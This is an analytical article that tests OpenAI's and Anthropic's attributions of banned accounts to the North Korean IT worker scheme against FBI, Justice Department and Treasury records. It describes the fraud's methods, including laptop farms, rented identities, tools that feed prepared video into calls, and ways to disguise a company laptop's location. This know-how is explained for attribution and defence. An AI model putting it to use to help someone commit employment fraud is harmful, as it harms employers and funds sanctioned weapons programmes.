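# Testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's North Korean IT worker attributions against US government evidence

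## The North Korean IT worker scheme and how an account is attributed to it

In the North Korean IT worker scheme, North Korea places its nationals in remote technology jobs under false or stolen identities and takes most of their pay. US government documents use the country's official name, the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK). A United Nations panel first reported on the workers in 2019, and US agencies have published warnings to employers since 2022. *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, cites a US Treasury figure of nearly $800 million for the schemes' revenue in 2024.

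In 2025 the AI companies OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) banned accounts and reported that people in the scheme had used their products to get and keep jobs. A judgement about who is behind an activity is called an attribution. Outsiders cannot inspect the banned accounts, but they can compare the companies' statements with what the FBI, the Justice Department and the Treasury have published about the scheme. That comparison means little until it is clear which parts of the scheme the companies and the agencies can each see.

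### How the scheme works

The workers answer to state bodies. The U.S. Departments of State and the Treasury and the FBI traced most of the overseas workforce to the Munitions Industry Department, the ruling party's weapons-production arm, in *Guidance on the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022). Others work for the atomic energy ministry, the army and some lesser-known offices. Abroad, the workers commonly operate under the name of a front company that looks independent but represents the state body. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that tracks breaches of UN sanctions, found delegations in at least eight countries in *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). It put 1,000 to 1,500 of the workers in China, far more than anywhere else. Some work from North Korea. A UN resolution required member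 states to send home North Koreans earning income on their territory by December 2019, so the workers have reason to hide their nationality even when the job is ordinary programming.

A worker starts by assuming another identity. Some forge a driving licence, passport or diploma, or pay a forger to combine a photograph with a real person's details. Others pay a real person for the use of an existing account on a freelance platform. According to the 2022 guidance, one worker often runs several identities, and members of a team share them. Both practices matter a good deal for attribution.

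The workers then apply for jobs in bulk. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes freelancers in South Asia and West Africa whom the workers pay to apply by hand to as many open positions as possible in a given period. A tool that drafts a passable CV in seconds is useful for applying at that volume. The workers also pay freelancers to sit interviews for them. Some workers appear on camera themselves using face-swapping software, which the FBI had noted in *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025).

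A company that hires the false persona usually has to post a laptop to somebody. A facilitator, a person outside North Korea who helps the workers, receives it at a plausible address and keeps it switched on and online. A home or office full of such machines is called a laptop farm. The worker connects from abroad with remote desktop software, or through a small device that relays the keyboard, screen and mouse over the internet, so the connection appears to the employer to come from an American house. According to the FBI, workers have lately spread their laptops over more farms with fewer machines in each, so that they lose fewer in a single raid. Raids can still be large. *FBI disrupts North Korean ‘laptop farm’ used to infiltrate US companies* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an operation in which agents seized nearly 190 laptops across Texas.

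The worker now does the job, or hires a freelancer in Pakistan, India or Nigeria to do it for a fraction of the salary. The monitoring team estimates typical earnings at $3,500 to $10,000 a month, a figure that 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) describes as more concrete than earlier estimates. The employer often pays into the bank account of a third party, who keeps a cut and forwards the rest. The money may then pass through payment services, cryptocurrency and private brokers before it reaches the state. The FBI estimates that the government takes 85 to 90 per cent, which would leave a worker on $5,000 a month with $500 to $750 at most.

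The public evidence is weakest on how the money reaches the North Korean state. 38 North criticised the monitoring team for assembling many examples of laundering without showing how they connect into one financial network. This gap matters because the flow of money to the state is a large part of what distinguishes the scheme from ordinary employment fraud.

### From job fraud to a named person

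In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, a much-cited article on computer intrusions, Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as reducing uncertainty on several levels, and reject the idea that a case is either solvable or not. For a chatbot account, the levels are four increasingly specific claims: the user is committing job fraud, the account belongs to the North Korean scheme, the user works for a particular organisation, and the user is a particular person. Good evidence for one claim may not support the next.

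The conversations alone can be strong evidence of job fraud. A user who asks for CVs in six names might run a CV-writing service, but an innocent explanation is harder to find if the same user then asks for a cover story about growing up in Ohio and for answers to questions that an interviewer is asking at that moment. None of these requests links the user to North Korea.

Analysts can attribute an account to the North Korean IT worker scheme in two ways. One is a behavioural match, in which the account's user acts like known members of the scheme. The other is a technical indicator, a trace such as an email address, web domain or IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) that can tie the account to an already identified actor.

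Behavioural matches are the less reliable of the two. The FBI warns that no single indicator reliably identifies a worker, that the signs overlap heavily with legitimate remote work, and that aggressive screening carries "unusually high risks of generating false positives". It advises looking for several signs that compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people use a chatbot for job applications and 500 of them work for the scheme. A pattern that fits 90 per cent of those 500, and one in a thousand of everybody else, flags 450 accounts correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. If a second sign is also required, and half of the correctly flagged accounts show it but only one in a hundred of the wrongly flagged ones do, 225 accounts are flagged correctly and 10 wrongly.

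The gain is that large only if the two signs are independent. Any contractor who travels is likely to work odd hours, log in from several countries and use a virtual private network (VPN, a service that hides a user's location), so five signs of that sort may be little better evidence than one. Someone could also imitate the signs deliberately. In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), AI agents copied the documented techniques of five state-linked hacking groups closely enough that an analyst could plausibly mistake them for the real groups, though the experiment concerned network intrusions and not job fraud.

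The FBI concludes from its investigations that North Korea is the only country that organises teams at the state level to get into Western companies through employment fraud. This makes North Korea a strong candidate when the evidence shows a disciplined team running dozens of personas. The argument is much weaker for a single account, because a lone fraudster or someone secretly holding two jobs could run one without state support.

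A technical indicator is stronger evidence when fewer people share it. An email address that agents found on a worker's own computer is therefore better evidence than a VPN's IP address, which thousands of unrelated people may use. But a match to that email address still depends on the earlier identification of the worker being correct, and in this scheme the address may belong to someone whose identity the workers stole or rented.

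An account can belong to the scheme even if the person using it isn't North Korean. For example, a freelancer in Lagos who uses a chatbot to send out applications for a North Korean team is working for the scheme, possibly without knowing it. The 2022 guidance describes hired staff who usually don't know who employs them. An attribution could therefore correctly link an account to the scheme but misidentify the user's nationality.

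Attributing an account to **a particular organisation** takes evidence of who sent the team abroad, which front company it worked under and where the wages ended up. The U.S. Department of the Treasury made such an attribution in *Treasury Sanctions Clandestine IT Worker Network Funding the DPRK’s Weapons Programs*. Treasury officials identified a trading company as a front that the Munitions Industry Department had used to send IT teams overseas, and gave the roles of individuals, including a representative and a team leader. Prompts to a chatbot will seldom contain this kind of evidence.

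Attributing an account to **a particular person** requires linking that person to its use through a photograph, a genuine passport, a device in their possession, or the testimony of a facilitator who dealt with them. Because teams share accounts, proof that a named worker used an account on Monday does not establish who used it on Tuesday.

### Who can see what

| Evidence | AI company | Employer or job platform | Investigators |
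|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Yes, on its own service | No | From a device, or from the AI company if they know to ask |
| Sign-up and connection data | For its own service | For its own service | By legal demand |
| Face and voice | Not from text conversations | In video calls | From photographs, recordings and witnesses |
| Wages | No | The account that receives the pay | Bank records along the route |
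| The employer's laptop | No | Software on it and its network traffic | The machine itself, after a seizure |
| Who gives the orders | Only if the user mentions it | No | From messages, testimony and intelligence |

An AI company sees only a small part of the scheme, but it sees that part in detail. It can read drafts of a worker's false application, including versions the worker never sent to any employer, but it cannot check whether the application led to a job because it does not see the payroll or the person who appeared on the video call.

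An account's sign-up data can also mislead. In May 2024, before OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 reports, the FBI said that US-based facilitators help North Korean IT workers buy and fund AI models, and it repeated this in July 2025. The name and payment card on an account may therefore belong to a US-based facilitator, while the person writing the prompts is in another country.

The *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) lists separate warning signs for job platforms and employers, which see different evidence. Platforms should look for several accounts that rely on one identity document, or an account holder whose name differs from the name on the payment account. Employers should watch for a face that does not match the photo ID, a refusal to appear on video, or a request for payment in cryptocurrency. An AI company can use some of the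 platform list, chiefly the login patterns of many accounts on one IP address or one account on many IP addresses. It cannot compare users' names with those on wage accounts, because it does not pay its users. According to the alert, however, language models can now remove one of the employers' old clues, the clumsy machine-translated profile.

Investigators have the widest reach. They can search homes, question facilitators and follow payments abroad. US law lets the Treasury Secretary or the Attorney General subpoena a foreign bank's overseas records if the bank has a correspondent account in the United States, which is an account it uses to do business in dollars. AI use is what investigators can most easily miss, because the laptop in a facilitator's home belongs to the employer, and any worker who consults a chatbot will probably do so on a different computer thousands of miles away.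 Investigators who seize the laptop may learn who connected to it and what work they did without finding any prompts.

The workers' own computers would reveal more. According to the FBI, most workers have to record their screens so that their managers can check on them. Such a recording would capture any open chatbot window. Material of this kind sometimes becomes public. *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, by the security firm Flare, describes internal timesheets for job applications and Google Translate logs in which workers checked their English against Korean. But prosecutors can prove a fraud without showing which software was used to write a CV, so the absence of ChatGPT or Claude from a court document is weak evidence that the defendants did not use them.

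### What counts as confirmation

Independent evidence can support a company's report at two levels, and it is easy to take one for the other.

Scheme-level corroboration is independent evidence that the scheme exists and works as the company described. For example, a chatbot company might ban forty accounts and announce that North Korean workers use its product to answer interview questions live. A year later, a facilitator in an unrelated case might testify that the workers she helped read their interview answers off a chatbot. Her testimony would support the company's description of the method, but it wouldn't show whether any of the forty accounts belonged to such a worker.

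Account-level corroboration is independent evidence that the particular accounts belonged to the scheme. Suppose agents search the facilitator's house and find a list of logins from her North Korean contacts, and one email address on the list matches the address for one of the forty accounts. The match is evidence from outside the company for that account, but not for the other thirty-nine unless something else links them to that account.

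Both kinds of support fail if the evidence is not independent. In circular reporting, two sources seem to confirm each other, but one drew on the other or both drew on a third. For example, a security firm might privately tell the chatbot company that a web domain is North Korean. The company bans every account registered with that domain and publishes its findings, and a government advisory then warns about the domain based on "industry reporting". A reader would count three sources, but all of them rely on the security firm's claim and would be wrong if the firm was.

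A milder version can arise even if nobody passes on a tip. US agencies have published lists of warning signs since 2022. If a company looks for those signs among its users, its description of the accounts it finds will agree with the government's, because it used the government's list to find them.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team says its 2025 report draws on governments, private-sector reporting and open sources. A sentence on North Korean hackers' use of AI cites OpenAI's own February 2025 report, so that sentence is not independent evidence for OpenAI's claims. For the hackers' accounts with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI tool, the team relies on information from a participating government but does not explain how that government obtained it.

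## How OpenAI and Anthropic linked accounts to North Korea

OpenAI published cases about IT workers in February and June 2025, and Anthropic published one in August. OpenAI wrote both times that it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. Anthropic called its users North Korean without that reservation. The users did much the same things on both services, so their behaviour alone doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic may have had better evidence, or it may have required less evidence before naming a country.

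### February 2025: OpenAI matches a published pattern

The first case appeared in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), which the company later republished separately as *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025). Users had ChatGPT write CVs, online profiles and cover letters for invented applicants, often tailored to a specific job advertisement. They also invented referees to vouch for the applicants and recommend them for vacancies. They drafted social media posts to find real people who would host laptops at home or lend their identities for background checks. They apparently used ChatGPT to answer technical and behavioural questions in interviews, though OpenAI saw nobody using its speech-to-speech tools.

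After apparently getting jobs, the users used ChatGPT to write code, troubleshoot and draft messages to colleagues. They also asked for cover stories for avoiding video calls, logging in from countries the employer had not authorised and keeping irregular hours. These requests are the best evidence of deception in the case, because an honest employee rarely needs such excuses. However, an American who had moved abroad without telling the employer might ask for the same help.

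OpenAI had some evidence from outside the conversations. The users relied on VPNs, remote-access software such as AnyDesk and internet phone lines, largely with an apparent US location, and some of their text appeared on LinkedIn. OpenAI judged the activity consistent with what Microsoft and Google had attributed to an IT worker scheme "potentially connected to North Korea". This match is based on behaviour, and OpenAI said only that the accounts were "potentially" part of a deceptive employment scheme and that it "cannot determine the locations or nationalities of the actors".

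As evidence, OpenAI published one example of a recruitment post. It gave no email addresses, IP addresses or account names, and it did not explain how it had found the accounts or say exactly how many there were. It said it had banned "dozens" in its investigation into deceptive employment schemes, in the plural, so the total may include accounts outside the group that resembled the North Korean scheme.

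OpenAI had more evidence in another case from the same February report, which concerned suspected North Korean hackers and was republished as *Cyber threat actors* (2025). After a tip from an industry partner about the accounts, OpenAI tentatively linked them to two named hacking groups. While debugging code, a user revealed web addresses that hosted program files apparently unknown to security vendors. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several vendors now detect the files. Outsiders could therefore examine some material from the operation, but they could not check the whole attribution because the link to one of the groups relied on an unnamed "credible source".

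### June 2025: OpenAI finds a division of labour

OpenAI published its second employment case in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and, as it had with the first, republished it under the title *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025). Users in the February case had created personas by hand. In the second case, some users tried to automate the work with looping scripts that generated CVs from job descriptions, skill templates and persona profiles, with consistent work histories, education and references. They also asked about building tools to track their applications.

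OpenAI divided the users into core operators and contractors. The core operators ran the automation and wrote what looked like advertisements for contractors in different parts of the world. They also drafted text about recruiting people in the United States to receive company laptops. The contractors used ChatGPT to complete job applications and to write what looked like messages to the core operators, asking about payments and the personas they were using.

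Those messages are the most informative evidence in either of OpenAI's employment cases. They suggest that several people were working for a paymaster, though they do not identify who it was. Such an arrangement would rule out the simplest innocent and semi-innocent explanations, such as an employee secretly holding two jobs.

The core operators also researched tools for working remotely under a false identity. They asked about Tailscale, which joins distant computers into one private network, and about OBS Studio, vdo.ninja and HDMI capture loops, which can feed prepared video into a call. OpenAI noted that such tools could help someone keep a hidden connection to a company's systems and get past identity checks that rely on live video. The operators also asked for help making a company laptop appear to be in the right country, evading its security software, and writing programs to move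 the mouse or keep the laptop awake.

OpenAI repeated its caveat about location and nationality almost word for word. It also reported that "some indicators" suggested operators in Africa were posing as job applicants, but it did not describe the indicators. The two statements are compatible if the indicators were weak or covered only a few users. The caveat about nationality is only weak evidence against a link to the scheme, because the scheme hires freelancers abroad. OpenAI called the core group "potential DPRK-linked threat actors" and wrote that some of the other users may have been contractors for that group.

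To support the comparison with North Korea, OpenAI linked to Google's research on IT workers and the Justice Department's announcement of a December 2024 indictment of fourteen North Koreans. It cited both for the pattern of behaviour and did not claim that either mentioned the accounts it had banned. This time it did not give the number of accounts, and it wrote that it could not independently assess whether the operations had succeeded.

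Elsewhere in the June report, OpenAI connected an operation that mass-produced political comments to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. In another case, it reported a user's claim, made in a prompt, to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but said it had no independent evidence for this. OpenAI was evidently willing to name an organisation when it thought the evidence was good enough, so its caution about names in the IT worker cases probably reflects the evidence it had.

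### October 2025: OpenAI declines to name North Korea

OpenAI's October update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), shows how the company handled accounts with more visible Korean links. OpenAI had banned a cluster of accounts whose users wrote mainly in Korean and sought help with malware, phishing emails and command-and-control systems, which hackers use to direct infected computers. The case did not involve remote jobs, but it raises the same question about who the users were.

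Several signs pointed towards North Korea. The users were active at times that fitted the UTC+8 and UTC+9 time zones. Their topics and some indicators overlapped with those in a report by the security firm Trellix on phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI called the overlap consistent with the security community's understanding of North Korean hackers, but wrote that it was "not able to independently make an attribution".

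The restraint makes sense because people in South Korea also write in Korean and live in UTC+9, and all of China is in UTC+8. The overlap with Trellix's research is more specific, but its reliability depends on whether Trellix identified the hackers correctly. OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious files in the campaigns Trellix described.

For another case in the October report, OpenAI gave evidence that outsiders could check, which it did not do for the Korean-language users or the job applicants. The case concerned accounts that overlapped with two China-linked hacking groups. At least one user had registered for ChatGPT with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, so an investigator who has one of those messages can compare the two addresses.

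In October, OpenAI declined to call the Korean-language users North Korean, but its wording differed less from that of February and June than this refusal suggests. All three times, it wrote that the activity was consistent with North Korean activity that others had described, without saying that it had established the link itself. Some press coverage left out this distinction. TechRadar called the October accounts North Korean in its headline, *OpenAI bans Chinese, North Korean hacker accounts using ChatGPT to launch surveillance*. In June, Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025) first said that the accounts "appear to be tied" to the scheme, then said the findings suggested that North Korea was advancing its use of AI.

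### August 2025: Anthropic names North Korean operatives

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) uses much firmer language. The company wrote that its investigation "revealed that North Korean operatives have been systematically leveraging Claude" to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. The report gives no confidence level and no caveat about the operatives' location or nationality.

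Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic said how it had found the accounts. It discovered "a large number" through recent public reporting on the scheme, then found more through private threat-intelligence sharing. It did not name the reports or partners, or explain how they led to particular accounts. It may have matched a published list of email addresses to its sign-up records, which would be a technical indicator, or searched for users who fit a published description of the workers' habits, which would be a behavioural match like OpenAI's.

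Anthropic's description of its response slightly favours the first possibility. After the case, it improved its tools for comparing activity on Claude with "known indicators of compromise", which are usually technical. If it found the accounts that way, its attribution had a firmer basis than OpenAI's, but also depended on others having identified the workers correctly.

The company broke the users' activity down as follows:

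| Activity on Claude | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend development (the part of a website or app that users see) | 61% | Building components in React, Vue or Angular |
| Programming and scripting | 26% | Python scripts, algorithms |
| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews, practice answers |
| Backend development (the server side) | 3% | Building interfaces between programs |

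Anthropic also wrote that about 80 per cent of the usage was consistent with active employment. The three coding categories add up to 90 per cent, so it presumably counted some of the coding as something else, such as tests for applicants, but it did not explain the calculation. It also did not give the number of accounts, the period, or whether the shares refer to conversations, messages or some other unit. The four categories add up to 100 per cent, but none covers CVs, cover letters or emails to colleagues, all of which Anthropic described elsewhere in the case. The table is a rough guide to what the users did, but it contributes little to the attribution because developers with no link to North Korea also build web pages in React for work.

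Anthropic divided the scheme into four phases: creating a persona, applying and interviewing, keeping the job, and generating revenue. It could see Claude being used in the first three. For the fourth, it cited the FBI's assessment that such operations earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for weapons programmes. Anthropic also inferred that each operator can now probably hold several jobs at once.

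According to Anthropic, the operators do not appear able to write code, debug problems or communicate professionally without Claude. Anthropic inferred this from what they asked Claude, since it could not watch them work without it. North Korea formerly had to train IT workers for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, which limited their number, and Anthropic concluded that AI had effectively removed this limit.

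The report illustrates the claim with prompts that Anthropic labelled as simulated and that its own threat intelligence team created, according to its announcement of the report. They include questions about how to use Outlook, how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, and what a colleague meant by a cheerful message about the season's first picnic. Others are requests for an example of an Australian phone number and a typical home location in greater Sydney. The prompts show what Anthropic says it saw, but they are not records of what a user typed. Anthropic published no email addresses, IP addresses or domains for this case.

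The announcement was also less careful than the full report about where the workers had found jobs. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that they were keeping positions at Fortune 500 companies "according to public reporting", but the announcement omitted that qualification and presented the jobs as part of what Anthropic had discovered. Someone who read only the announcement would think Anthropic had traced the accounts to particular employers.

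### Known infrastructure in the "Contagious Interview" case

The same August report describes a second North Korean case with very different evidence. In the "Contagious Interview" campaign, hackers pose as employers and send software developers fake job offers and coding tests that contain malware. Anthropic reported that a member of this campaign created four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. Its automated systems immediately banned two, and the user abandoned the other two without sending a prompt from any of the four.

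Anthropic had no conversations to read, so the only behaviour on Claude it could match was the creation of the accounts. It relied on infrastructure associated with North Korea, including IP addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had reported. It did not specify which addresses matched, or whether they triggered the bans or only helped it identify the user afterwards. Readers can look up this research, unlike the unnamed reports in the IT worker case.

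This kind of evidence does not show what the user wanted. Anthropic listed possible aims, such as improving malware or writing more convincing lures, but based them on the campaign's past conduct and wrote only that the hackers "may have intended" them.

| Case | How the company described the users | How it found the accounts | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025, job fraud | Consistent with the scheme; location and nationality unknown | Not stated | One recruitment post |
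| OpenAI, June 2025, job fraud | Same caveat; core group "potential DPRK-linked" | Not stated | A list of uses; links to Google and the indictment |
| OpenAI, October 2025, malware | Consistent with North Korean hackers; no attribution of its own | Not stated | A list of uses; a link to Trellix |
| Anthropic, August 2025, job fraud | "North Korean operatives" | Public reporting and private sharing | Usage shares; simulated prompts |
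| Anthropic, August 2025, Contagious Interview | North Korean threat actor | Automated detection | Named sources for the infrastructure |

Both companies may have given the authorities more information than they published. OpenAI wrote in February and June that it had shared insights with industry peers and relevant authorities, and Anthropic wrote that it had shared its findings with the authorities. Neither said which agencies received the material or whether it included account details. Government investigators may be able to check individual accounts that outsiders cannot. A later government statement about the workers' use of AI could also draw on the companies' own findings.

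### Nothing new on IT workers in the 2026 threat reports

Neither company added an IT worker case in its main threat reports of 2026. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covered scams, influence operations and a case of "virtual targeting". Its later reports were narrower. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), covered a single campaign. The October report concerned Russian and Iranian operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

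Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It contains no cases involving North Korea or IT workers. The only case in its scams section is about a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps with AI personas posing as people. Anthropic said it chose notable and novel examples over typical ones, so it may have left out the IT worker scheme because it had already described it in 2025. The omission is therefore weak evidence that IT workers stopped using Claude.

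The September report shows a change in how Anthropic presents attributions. Anthropic had high confidence that one pair of Iranian surveillance units was associated with state security bodies, but only low confidence that a contractor ran a Chinese operation against Uyghurs. It also named the sources of two tips that had led it to accounts. A research project on the Wagner Group provided the tip about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI provided the one about a Kenyan operation. For the dating apps, Anthropic published domains, an IP address and app package names.

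Anthropic also warned in its discussion of cyberattacks that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". One person with AI can now do work that used to need a team. This could also apply to job fraud, because a single fraudster with a script can produce dozens of tailored CVs. The problem affects the contractors' messages about pay that OpenAI saw in June 2025 less, because they point to more than one person.

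## What the FBI, Justice Department and Treasury have shown

US investigators can gather far more evidence about the scheme than the AI companies can, but how much of it the public sees depends on the kind of document an agency publishes. An FBI advisory gives employers the bureau's conclusions, usually without the evidence. To obtain an indictment, prosecutors must persuade a grand jury that there is probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. A defendant who pleads guilty admits the offence in court, and the judge must find that the facts support the plea. The Treasury adds a person or entity to its sanctions list through a designation, an administrative finding that officials make without a trial. Anyone on the list can petition for removal.

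### What the FBI has written about AI

The FBI mentioned AI in three advisories between May 2024 and July 2025 but named no product in any of them. It also issued the joint alert of July 2026 with the State Department and ten allied nations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

| Document | Exact wording | What the AI is for |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, May 2024 | Facilitators help to buy "web services, such as artificial intelligence models and background check programs" | Not stated |
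| FBI, January 2025 | Workers "using artificial intelligence and face-swapping technology during video job interviews" | Hiding who is on camera |
| FBI, July 2025 | Repeats the May 2024 wording; a hand wave "may prompt a malfunction in AI generated video" | Not stated; faking video |
| *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities*, July 2026 | "the integration of AI"; "large language models to produce convincing profiles and communications" | Hiding identities; writing in a second language |

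The May 2024 wording is the closest of the FBI's own statements to what OpenAI and Anthropic later described, but it is vague, because an "artificial intelligence model" could be a chatbot, an image generator or face-swapping software. The FBI published the advisory on 16 May, the same day the Justice Department made a seizure in the case of Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to overseas IT workers. Several services on the FBI's list resemble Didenko's, so the advisory may draw on that investigation, although the FBI did not cite it.

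The FBI's January 2025 sentence about AI appears in a tip on checking applicants' identities. It concerns faces on a video call, which a text chatbot does not produce, and the FBI did not specify whether the AI was the face-swapping software or another tool. The FBI wrote that workers had been seen using AI this way, but did not say how often, in which cases or who had seen them. In July it replaced the sentence with the hand-wave test for employers.

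Of the four documents, only the joint alert mentions large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. In it, the governments wrote that North Koreans "may use" them but did not report that investigators had caught anyone doing so.

In an October 2026 advisory, the FBI gave employers a longer list of the workers' habits, which does not include using AI. The list covers remote-access software and hardware, frequent changes of bank account and address, and the use of OBS Studio with a VDO.Ninja plugin, two of the tools that OpenAI's users had asked about in 2025. The FBI based its conclusion about North Korea's unique role on "investigations over the last several years", which outsiders cannot check from the advisory.

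### Indictments and guilty pleas

The December 2024 indictment that OpenAI cited accuses fourteen North Koreans of four conspiracies, according to SecurityWeek: to violate US sanctions law, commit wire fraud, launder money and commit identity theft. Defendants in North Korea or China are unlikely to stand trial in the United States, so a court may never test the allegations against them.

Cases against people US authorities can arrest have gone further. On 30 June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers. According to court documents, the workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 US companies. The totals combine searches of eight locations in October 2024, when agents recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, and of another 21 in June 2025, when they seized about 137 laptops. A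 search warrant requires only probable cause, so the searches alone don't prove that all 29 sites were laptop farms.

The department announced two indictments that day, one in Massachusetts and one in Georgia. The Georgia indictment charges four North Koreans over the theft of cryptocurrency worth more than $900,000. It alleges that they travelled to the United Arab Emirates on North Korean travel documents, which is unusually direct evidence of nationality, and worked there as a team. One took a job at an Atlanta blockchain company under a stolen identity. Another joined a Serbian company as "Bryan Cho", then recommended "Peter Xiao", who was another of the defendants. None of the four was in custody when the department published the charges, which it described as "merely allegations".

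Five guilty pleas followed in November 2025. According to the Justice Department, three Americans admitted in another Georgia court to lending their identities to overseas workers and keeping employers' laptops at home. Two of them also took drug tests for the workers. Erick Ntekereze Prince pleaded guilty in Florida to supplying supposedly "certified" workers through a company. Didenko pleaded guilty in Washington to wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft. In a separate release on that plea, the Justice Department said Didenko managed as many as 871 proxy identities.

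These pleas are strong evidence of fraud but weaker evidence that the workers were North Korean, because wire fraud conspiracy is a crime whatever the workers' nationality. The department says the four Americans knew the workers were outside the United States, but it does not say they knew where the workers came from. The court documents filed with the pleas describe the workers as North Korean, but that identification must rest mainly on other evidence if the facilitators never learned whom they were helping. For Prince's scheme, some of that evidence may lie behind an earlier indictment, from January 2025, in which the Justice Department named two North Korean defendants, Jin Sung-Il and Pak Jin-Song.

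The department also claims more in its headline figures than in its descriptions of the individual cases. It wrote that the fraud behind the five pleas generated more than $2.2 million for the North Korean regime, but in the Georgia and Florida cases it traced most of the salaries only as far as "the IT workers overseas". It announced the pleas alongside forfeiture complaints for more than $15 million. Prosecutors allege that a North Korean military hacking group stole that money from cryptocurrency platforms, so the sum does not measure IT workers' earnings.

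### The October 2026 charges and searches

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people in Ohio and searches of more than 40 homes in Texas. The Ohio indictment concerns about $3 million in pay from more than 70 companies, and the seized devices, about 187 in all, came from the Texas operation. Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, attributed the $3 million and the 70 employers to the Texas operation, but the department did not establish that connection. The department did not respond when Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, asked whether the two were linked.

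The 14 defendants are two Americans, ten people based in China and two whose names remain under seal. The release doesn't give the nationalities of the ten in China, though Greig reported that the indictment covers both Chinese and North Korean nationals. The department said it believes the revenue went to "sanctioned entities controlled by the DPRK" but did not name them.

The release lists eleven Gmail addresses that North Korean operatives allegedly used in the schemes, and encourages employers to screen for them. Any company that keeps sign-up records, including an AI company, can search them for these addresses. A match would be strong technical evidence of a link to the schemes, although investigators have not published how they identified the addresses' users.

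The department's account probably contains some industry evidence. The department wrote that the security firm CrowdStrike tracks this group of workers and helpers as "Famous Chollima", and the FBI called coordination with the private sector central to the operation. The release does not separate industry evidence from what agents found themselves.

### AI products in the court cases

The department's descriptions of the June 2025, November 2025 and October 2026 cases do not mention the workers using ChatGPT, Claude or any other AI model. The June 2025 release uses the words "artificial intelligence" only to describe a victim, a Californian defence contractor whose files a worker allegedly took. The methods listed for the Ohio case are stolen or fabricated documents, VPNs, proxies and remote-access software. Greig, who drew on the Ohio indictment itself, reported forged identity documents,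 a shell company and packages sent to China, but no use of AI.

However, press releases and news reports omit much of the detail in indictments, agents' affidavits and plea agreements, so they cannot establish whether any court filing names a chatbot.

The dates of the crimes partly explain the lack of references to chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The cryptocurrency thefts in the first Georgia case took place in February and March 2022, and the three Americans in the other Georgia case stopped helping the workers that November, so workers in those cases had little or no opportunity to use ChatGPT. References to chatbots would be most likely in the other cases, which ran later: Prince's scheme until August 2024, the Massachusetts scheme until October 2024 and the Ohio scheme until about July 2025.

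### The Treasury's designations

Prosecutors have mostly convicted facilitators, while Treasury officials have focused on the organisations behind the workers and the people who move their money. The table lists the main organisation in each action and the sums officials linked to it.

| Date | Organisation | Role, according to the Treasury | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Korea Sobaeksu Trading Company | Front for the Munitions Industry Department, which used it to send IT teams abroad | None for this network |
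| August 2025 | Shenyang Geumpungri | Chinese front for Chinyong, made up of a delegation of IT workers | Over $1 million in profits for Chinyong and Sinjin since 2021 |
| November 2025 | Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Company | Ran worker delegations in two Chinese cities | None for its workers |
| March 2026 | Amnokgang Technology Development Company | Managed delegations of workers overseas | Part of about $2.5 million that a Vietnamese businessman converted into cryptocurrency |
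| October 2026 | First Financial and Technical Development Center | Used workers based in Russia | Over $750,000 from six workers since 2025 |

The August action, announced in the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Fraud Network Funding DPRK Weapons Programs* (2025), also named a Russian, Andreyev. According to The Hacker News' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions DPRK IT-Worker Scheme* (2025), Andreyev worked with a North Korean consular official to turn nearly $600,000 in cryptocurrency into cash. The same article includes a passage from Anthropic's August report about workers who keep jobs at Fortune 500 companies, so a hurried reader could mistake Anthropic's claims for the Treasury's.

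The formal ground for a sanctions designation is often narrower than the account in the press release, so a designation is not in itself a finding that the person or company took part in job fraud. *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds* describes how the Mangyongdae company's workers used Chinese nationals to hide the origin of their earnings, but Treasury listed the company for operating in North Korea's information technology industry. The order it used does not require it to show that a company defrauded an American employer. In July 2025 Treasury used the same order to list a trade representative "for being a North Korean person", a category that includes people who have earned money for the state.

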